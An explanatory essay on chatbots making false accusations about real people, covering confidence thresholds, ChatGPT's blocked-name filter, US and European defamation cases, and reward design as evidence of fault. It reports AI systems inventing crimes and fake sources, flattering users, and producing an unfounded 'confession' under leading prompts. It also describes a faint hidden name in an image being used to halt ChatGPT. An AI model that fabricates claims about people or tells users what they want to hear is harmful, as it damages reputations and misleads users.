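A system can require more evidence for a claim that someone committed a crime than for a claim about where they were born. Suppose it drafts 1,000 accusations, and a checker correctly estimates the chance that each is true: 30% for 400 of them, 70% for 300, 90% for 200 and 99% for 100. Of these, 609 are true and 391 are false. If a true accusation earns 1 point and silence earns 0, the last column shows what the penalty for a false accusation must be for a model to apply the same threshold.

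| Minimum chance of being true | False accusations shown | True accusations withheld | Equivalent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 391 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 111 | 120 | 1 |
| 80% | 21 | 330 | 4 |
| 95% | 1 | 510 | 19 |

The first step, to 50%, removes 280 false accusations and withholds 120 true ones. Going from 80% to 95% removes 20 more false accusations but withholds 180 more true ones, or nine true statements for each person it protects. Whether that is acceptable depends on who is asking and what else they can consult. These numbers are invented, and a real checker would also misjudge some of the chances.

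Training with a fixed penalty builds a single confidence threshold into the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes training one model to follow different confidence targets, which might let an operator require 95% confidence for claims about crimes and 50% for claims about birthplaces.

A high threshold affects famous and obscure people differently. A true account of a senator's conviction usually passes because many documents support it. The first newspaper report that a senator took bribes may fail because it is the only source, although readers may need it most then. Most accusations against private people will fail, whether true or false. To withhold less useful information, the system can report who made an allegation and what stage the case has reached, instead of stating guilt as fact or saying nothing.

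### The names ChatGPT would not write

The bluntest remedy is to refuse to discuss a person at all. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever the name David Mayer came up. 404 Media found that the names of Turley and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain had the same effect anywhere in a prompt. Ars Technica attributed this to a hard-coded filter between the model and the user. It also listed Hood, David Faber and the Italian data protection expert Guido Scorza among the affected names.

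The reasons for the blocks are only partly known. In April 2023, OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements about Hood after he threatened to sue, and Ars Technica suggests the first block may date from then. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* notes that Scorza had written about using European privacy law to have his data deleted, while Zittrain had made no complaint and did not know why his name was on the list. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and ethics at Oxford, said in Deccan Herald that legal risk might explain some of the blocks. OpenAI lifted the block on Mayer's name, saying one of its tools had flagged it by mistake.

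A name filter can stop a known false claim without retraining the model, which makes it useful in an emergency. But the filter on Hood's name also prevented ChatGPT from telling users that he was the whistleblower. It did not apply to the version of the model OpenAI offers to software developers, so the false claim could still appear there. A name filter might also miss a description such as "the mayor in the banknote bribery case".

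The filter also affected people who shared a blocked name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help with a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. The filter also let strangers interrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid Mayer's name in faint letters in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A website owner could likewise add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from processing it.

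### When should a chatbot answer?

The case for caution starts with the harm to the person described. Venn can't correct a false accusation that she never sees, whereas a user who gets "I don't know" can look elsewhere.

The argument for letting chatbots answer questions about people is that true accusations can protect others. A tenant may want to know that a landlord has lost several cases over unreturned deposits, and a voter may want to know that a candidate was convicted of fraud. If companies block names in response to complaints, people with lawyers can suppress information about things they really did. A refusal can also hurt the person it is meant to protect, because it may suggest that they have something to hide.

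Techdirt argues that language models are tools and that people who publish their output without checking it should be responsible for the result. It is reasonable to expect a journalist to check, but harder to expect it of someone asking about a new neighbour, because the person asking publishes nothing and may find no source that settles the matter.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the system withholds individual claims instead of refusing to discuss a person. Chen, Asai and colleagues' model removed most of its false statements while keeping almost all the true ones, which blocking the subject's name cannot do. Asked why Venn left her last job, such a system might reply, "The club's website lists Orla Venn as treasurer since 2017. I found nothing reliable about her previous job." This reply is less detailed than a story about missing money, but it includes what the evidence supports,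 and the approach doesn't affect other people who share her name.

Users may still give lower ratings to answers that withhold unsupported accusations. In Hosking and colleagues' study, refusals lowered quality scores more than any other fault, though shoppers in the RLHS trial rated honest advice only slightly lower. A developer who trains a model to withhold such accusations and then picks the next version by thumbs-up ratings could lose the improvement, so the developer also has to check for unsupported accusations when choosing a version.

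## When is a developer legally responsible for what its model says about someone?

Courts in the United States and Europe have begun to decide who is legally responsible for a false accusation generated by a model. Under American law, the person accused must show that the company was at fault, even if the accusation was false and did damage. A reward that favours false claims might be evidence of fault, but none of the rulings below depended on how a company rewarded its model. The cases are part of the evidence on false claims about people, but they cannot show that engagement training causes such claims.

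### What a plaintiff has to prove

The details of defamation law vary by state. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware court opinion, lists five elements of a defamation claim: the statement was defamatory, someone other than the plaintiff received it, it referred to the plaintiff, the recipient would understand its damaging meaning, and it caused injury.

Suppose a chatbot tells a member of a rowing club that Orla Venn, the club's treasurer, stole £200 from the cash tin. The reply names her, another person has read it, and an accusation of theft damages a treasurer's reputation. If she did not take the money, she can establish most of the elements of defamation. She still has to show that the developer was at fault, and the degree of fault required depends on whether she is a private person or a public figure.

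A private person usually has to show negligence, meaning that the company took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court barred states from holding publishers liable for defamation without fault. A public figure has to show actual malice, meaning that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Actual malice does not require ill will. The public figure must prove it with clear and convincing evidence, a higher bar than the usual "more likely than not".

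These standards developed around newspapers, where an editor normally reads a story before it is printed, but nobody at OpenAI or Google reads a chatbot's reply before the user does. Adams explains that the state of mind must belong to the people responsible for the publication, so a plaintiff can't solve this problem by attributing malice to the model.

Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects websites from liability for what other people post. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh discusses why it doesn't protect a company from liability for text its own model generates. Google did not claim Section 230 protection when it asked Adams to dismiss the case. It argued about damages, publication and actual malice, and accepted, for that motion only, that a model's output can be defamatory.

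### The American cases

The most complete ruling so far favoured the developer. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023. Fred Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and it replied that the suit accused Walters of defrauding the foundation and embezzling from it. Walters had no part in the case. Riehl doubted the claim and found within 90 minutes that it was false.

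On 19 May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the order at length. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the reply as fact. It also found no negligence, because Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. Walters argued that OpenAI released ChatGPT knowing it would make mistakes, but the court considered this a demand for liability without fault. As a public figure, he also had to meet a higher standard, which according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) meant showing that OpenAI knew the statements were false or was aware that they probably were. He had also conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

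The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has a stronger set of facts. His complaint, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), lists 22 statements that Google's models made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. The statements included false claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had been convicted of assault, and that he had shot a man over a parking space. The models cited nonexistent articles as support, attributing some to real journalists. Google has not argued that any of the statements is true.

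On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a Delaware court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether he could possibly win, so the ruling is not a finding that Google defamed him. Federal courts apply a stricter standard, which requires a "plausible" claim. The Georgia court also refused to dismiss Walters's case in January 2024, and OpenAI won 16 months later.

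Starbuck is suing Google over the statements from 2025. Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, also made false claims about him in 2023, including that he admired a white supremacist, but Adams treats those only as possible evidence of what Google knew. Bloomberg's account of the ruling, in Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), instead describes the case as being about Bard. Starbuck had also sued Meta, whose chatbot falsely said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) reports that he and Meta settled, so that case set no precedent.

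The remaining suits show other kinds of harm. Wolf River Electric, a solar energy contractor in Minnesota, noticed customers cancelling contracts. Bensinger reports in *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?* that the customers had read on Google that the state's attorney general had sued the firm over deceptive sales and reached a settlement. No such suit existed. Wolf River is a company, not a named person in the sense used here, but its lost contracts are the kind of damage Walters could not show.

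A Utah man named Murray alleges that a Google AI Overview, the summary above the search results, invented sex crime allegations against him. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?*, he says strangers confronted him in shops, clients left, and his cleaners' mother stopped them from coming to his home.

Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X over AI output that overstated the legal findings against him. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens. A court found that he had failed to register the sale but left the fraud claims undecided, and he later settled without admitting them. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, Grok nevertheless said a federal court had ruled that he committed securities fraud. Such a case may be harder to win than one about a wholly invented crime, because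 American law allows small errors when the gist of a statement is true. A judge would have to decide whether the difference between an accusation and a ruling is small.

| Case | False or disputed claim | Who saw it | Notice to the company | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Accused of embezzlement | One journalist, who did not believe it | No retraction request | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
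| Starbuck v. Meta | Took part in the Capitol attack | Not reported | Not reported | Settled |
| Starbuck v. Google | Sexual assault, a shooting, convictions | Allegedly two strangers, family, colleagues and many users | Posts from 2023, legal letters in July and August 2025 | Dismissal refused, July 2026 |
| Wolf River v. Google | Settled a deceptive sales case | Customers who cancelled | Tried Google's correction tools | Moved to federal court; Wolf River asked to return to state court |
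| Murray v. Alphabet | Sex crimes | Allegedly relatives, clients and strangers | Not reported | Moved to federal court |
| Grybniak v. Google and v. X | A court held him responsible for fraud | Not reported | Allegedly told both companies | Filed by mid-2026 |

### Do disclaimers protect the company?

ChatGPT had given Riehl several warnings. AEI, an American think tank, notes that the chatbot told him it could not open the link he had sent and had no information about the period when the lawsuit began. AEI argues that the ruling encourages companies to be open about their products' faults. OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn, who have an obvious interest, also present the company's warnings as evidence of care.

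Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that Walters's side compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …". Repeating a rumour with a caveat can still ruin someone. Goldman objects on more practical grounds that if a standard disclaimer is enough to avoid liability, no one can win this kind of lawsuit, however serious the accusation.

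How far the Georgia ruling extends depends on what persuaded the court. The law firm Benesch reads it as holding that the warnings themselves refuted any claim that readers would take ChatGPT's reply as fact. But the passages Goldman quotes also rely on Riehl's experience of ChatGPT making things up. Starbuck describes a very different reader, a woman whose mothers' group had looked him up while deciding whether to support his business causes. She asked him whether it was true that "all those women" had accused him.

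Adams declined to consider Google's disclaimers at this stage, because nothing in the record showed what they said, how prominent they were or who had seen them. Those details should matter. Readers can tell which claim to doubt from a specific warning such as "I could not open this document", but not from a permanent line saying that the chatbot can make mistakes, which applies equally to Venn's job title and to her supposed theft.

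### Users who provoke a false reply

Google argues that manipulative prompts may have produced some of the output Starbuck relies on. If a user asks a chatbot to invent a scandal, the user knows the result is fiction. If only its subject reads a false reply, nobody has published it to a third party.

Some of the questions in Starbuck's complaint were leading. One was how many victims he had, and the model answered that at least eight women had come forward. The complaint attributes some queries to a third party but often does not identify who asked, so it does not rule out Google's argument.

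People also ask leading questions in good faith. In Aachen, Germany, users searched for why a senior doctor had left his post, and Google's AI Mode wrongly linked him to a serious criminal allegation against another man, according to Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026). Jung and Gonen found that models invent more when a question assumes that something happened. A developer can therefore expect ordinary users to prompt false replies unintentionally, and should test for such cases.

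### Who read it, and what the company knew

Courts can presume that somebody read a false story printed in a newspaper, but a chatbot writes each reply for one person, and the next person who asks may get a different one. Google objected that Starbuck had not identified who received the 22 statements. Adams replied that Starbuck did not need to name them at this stage, but Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that Starbuck would probably have to identify the two strangers and have them testify.

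An obscure plaintiff would find it harder to show that anyone read the accusation. If 40 people ask a chatbot about Venn and it calls her a thief in 1% of its replies, there is about a 33% chance that at least one of them has read that claim. She could find out whether anyone did, and who, only from the company's logs.

The states also disagree about whether the reader has to believe the claim. The Georgia court gave weight to the fact that Riehl did not believe it, while Delaware does not require proof that anyone did. Walters might have had a stronger argument on that point in Delaware, but he would still have failed to show fault.

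Notice matters because a company that has received a complaint can no longer claim it didn't know. Starbuck posted about Bard's claims in December 2023, tagging Google's chief executive. An employee who had tested Bard contacted him that day, tried to help and later wrote that she had failed and resigned. His lawyers sent letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements he is suing over.

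Google replies that nobody has shown what those letters said or that they reached the people responsible for its models. A developer can also argue that a model generates each reply anew, so a complaint about one false claim does not identify the next. Google could not have predicted the claim about the parking space shooting from a letter about Bard's white supremacist story. But someone who reports that a model keeps inventing crimes about him has identified a specific risk, and companies can respond. OpenAI, for example, blocked several names in ChatGPT, although this made it noticeably less useful. Adams did not decide whether Google could and should have acted, but held that Starbuck did not have to explain in his complaint how it could have done so.

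### Europe: injunctions and data protection

German courts have moved faster, partly because a plaintiff there can seek an order to stop a false statement without proving fault. In the first half of 2026, a Munich court ruled against Google over AI Overviews that had connected two publishing companies to fraudulent schemes. None of the sources Google linked contained the claims. Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026) reports that the court treated the overviews as Google's own statements and found a disclaimer insufficient. Google had argued that users could check the sources. According to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*, the court answered that the summaries would be pointless if users had to.

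Google announced an appeal and then settled, so no higher court reviewed the decision. On 24 September 2026 the Aachen court relied on that decision when it ordered Google to stop repeating the accusation against the doctor or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation. He had sent Google a detailed explanation in August, and Google had declined to act. The court made its order without hearing from Google, which can still challenge it. In June a Berlin court took the opposite view and treated AI Overviews as a form of search result, but that case was a trademark dispute in which the summary accurately repeated what other sites said.

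People can also challenge false statements about themselves under data protection law. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen. He had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it generated a false story in which he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third. The story included true details, such as his home town. An American libel claim over that reply would fail if only Holmen had read it, but European data protection rules require companies to keep personal data accurate whether or not anyone else has seen it.

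Binns and Edwards argue that the rights to correct and erase personal data may protect people better than libel law, which focuses on compensating them after the harm is done. These rights are technically hard to apply to trained models, because a company can stop a chatbot from displaying a false claim, but removing one association from the model's parameters is still a research problem.

### Could the reward be evidence of fault?

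In his complaint, Starbuck blames political bias. He mentions competition for market share but does not claim that Google trained its models on clicks, ratings or return visits. Accounts of the other American libel suits describe invented or overstated claims and failed attempts to correct them, but do not mention a reward signal. Lawsuits about harm to users have made stronger claims about how models are designed. In 2025, for example, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleged that OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence.

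Some plaintiffs do challenge the product's design. Ashley MacIsaac, the fiddler whom Google's summary falsely called a sex offender, argues that AI Overviews had a defective design and that Google "knew, or ought to have known" that they could return false information, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* (2026) reports. Attack of the Fanboy's *Man sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped wife plan to poison him* describes a case that closely resembles the fault of endorsement. James Gates alleges that GPT-4o fed his wife's fears about him and referred to his "narcissistic, manipulative personality". Prosecutors dropped the charges against her for lack of evidence, and no court has tested his account. His claims include defective design and failure to warn, but the article does not mention the model's reward.

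A design claim avoids some of the problems of libel because it can focus on the company's choices instead of one sentence. Such a claim treats the model as a product, but OpenAI argued in October 2026, in a case about a mass shooting, that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Field (2026) in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Public figures may also be unable to use a design claim when the harm is to their reputation, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that they cannot escape the actual malice rule by suing for emotional distress instead.

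In a libel case based on negligence, Venn would have to show that a careful developer would have rewarded its model differently. Suppose internal tests showed that an engagement reward increased false accusations, and that a veto on such claims would have prevented most of them with little loss of usefulness. Releasing the model without the veto would then look careless. The Walters ruling doesn't exclude this argument, because Walters offered no evidence about what OpenAI should have done. But Goldman points out that a court which measures care by industry practice favours the largest companies, since they set the practice. If every major developer trained on thumbs-up ratings, a court might consider that reasonable.

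Venn might also have to link the reward to the accusation against her. In the earlier example, a model trained on engagement made false and damaging claims in 2% of its replies, compared with 1.4% for the control. If the reward only added such claims and never prevented any, the share that would not have occurred without it is

(2 − 1.4) / 2 = 30%.

That is below the 50% she needs for "more likely than not", which requires the reward to more than double the rate. Some American courts have reasoned this way in cases about toxic substances. The same arithmetic gives 18% for a rise like that in El and Zou's election task, from 5.70% to 6.97%, and 83% for the rise from about one fabrication per game to six in the prosecutor experiment. Those figures concern different faults in small research models, so they only illustrate how large an effect would have to be. A court might not require this link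 if it considered the decision to release the model careless in itself.

Actual malice is even harder to prove, because a developer can know that a reward makes false claims more common without knowing that any particular claim is false. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court held that publishing a story to increase profits is not enough to prove actual malice, although motive can count alongside other evidence. Training a model for engagement resembles trying to sell more newspapers in this respect. The evidence would be much stronger if staff had seen the model repeatedly accuse a particular person, recognised that the reward encouraged it, and kept the reward because usage was rising.

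OpenAI's GPT-4o update made the model flatter users. A plaintiff could also cite it to argue that developers now know the risk of rewarding user approval, though that episode exposed a risk of flattery rather than of false claims about people.

### When a chatbot confesses

Starbuck's most unusual evidence was text that Gemini generated in response to a prompt. According to this text, Gemini's false claims resulted from "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disagree with, and it had delivered false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. If both statements were true, they would be strong evidence of malice and publication.

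Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to believe the chatbot's statements about Google while insisting that its statements about him were invented. Adams accepted the chatbot's "admission" for the time being. She reasoned that a model might be able to examine its own design, might therefore detect a bias and might have reported it accurately, and that Google could challenge this after both sides had exchanged evidence. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, repeats her description of the theory as "sensational".

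The confession is weak evidence because a language model has no memory of its training and, unless its developer connects it to company records, no access to executives' motives or a count of affected users. It can make up a convincing figure just as it can make up a convincing newspaper article. According to Starbuck's complaint, Bard also wrote that Google had apologised to him, which he says never happened.

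Sycophancy makes the problem worse, because a user who believes that Google is persecuting him will be pleased to hear the chatbot agree. The confession may therefore be an unsupported accusation against people outside the conversation, in this case Google's executives, just as the false claims about Starbuck were.

Testing could show how much weight such a confession deserves. An expert could put equally leading questions to the model about wrongdoing that never took place and count how often it admits to it. Suppose it confesses 60% of the time when the accusation is false and 90% when it is true. A judge who thought there was a 5% chance that Google had engineered the bias should then raise that estimate only to

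(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 7%.

The complaint also includes a comparison that is more useful because others could repeat it. According to the complaint, Bard wrote arguments for executing Starbuck but refused to write them for executing the Democratic politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. One pair of prompts proves little because replies vary by chance. Hundreds of matched pairs could show whether a model treats conservatives differently, though not whether anyone at Google intended it.

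### What discovery could reveal

Before a trial, American courts can order each side to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, a process called discovery. This could replace the chatbot's account of its training with Google's records: which reward signals the company used, how heavily it weighted them, what it found when it tested for false claims, and who read Starbuck's letters. Logs might also show how many users received the 22 statements. A plaintiff could also ask for the reward models and have an expert compare their scores as described earlier.

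A plaintiff who wants to rely on reward design will need an expert who can interpret the records and explain what a different reward would have changed. In Walters's case, OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce hallucinations were "industry-leading", and Walters did not try to rebut him.

Some of what companies disclose may reach the public. A clinic at New York University's law school asked the Georgia court to open the sealed parts of the Walters record, and neither side objected. Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) granted the request, finding that nobody had shown that harm to privacy clearly outweighed the public interest.
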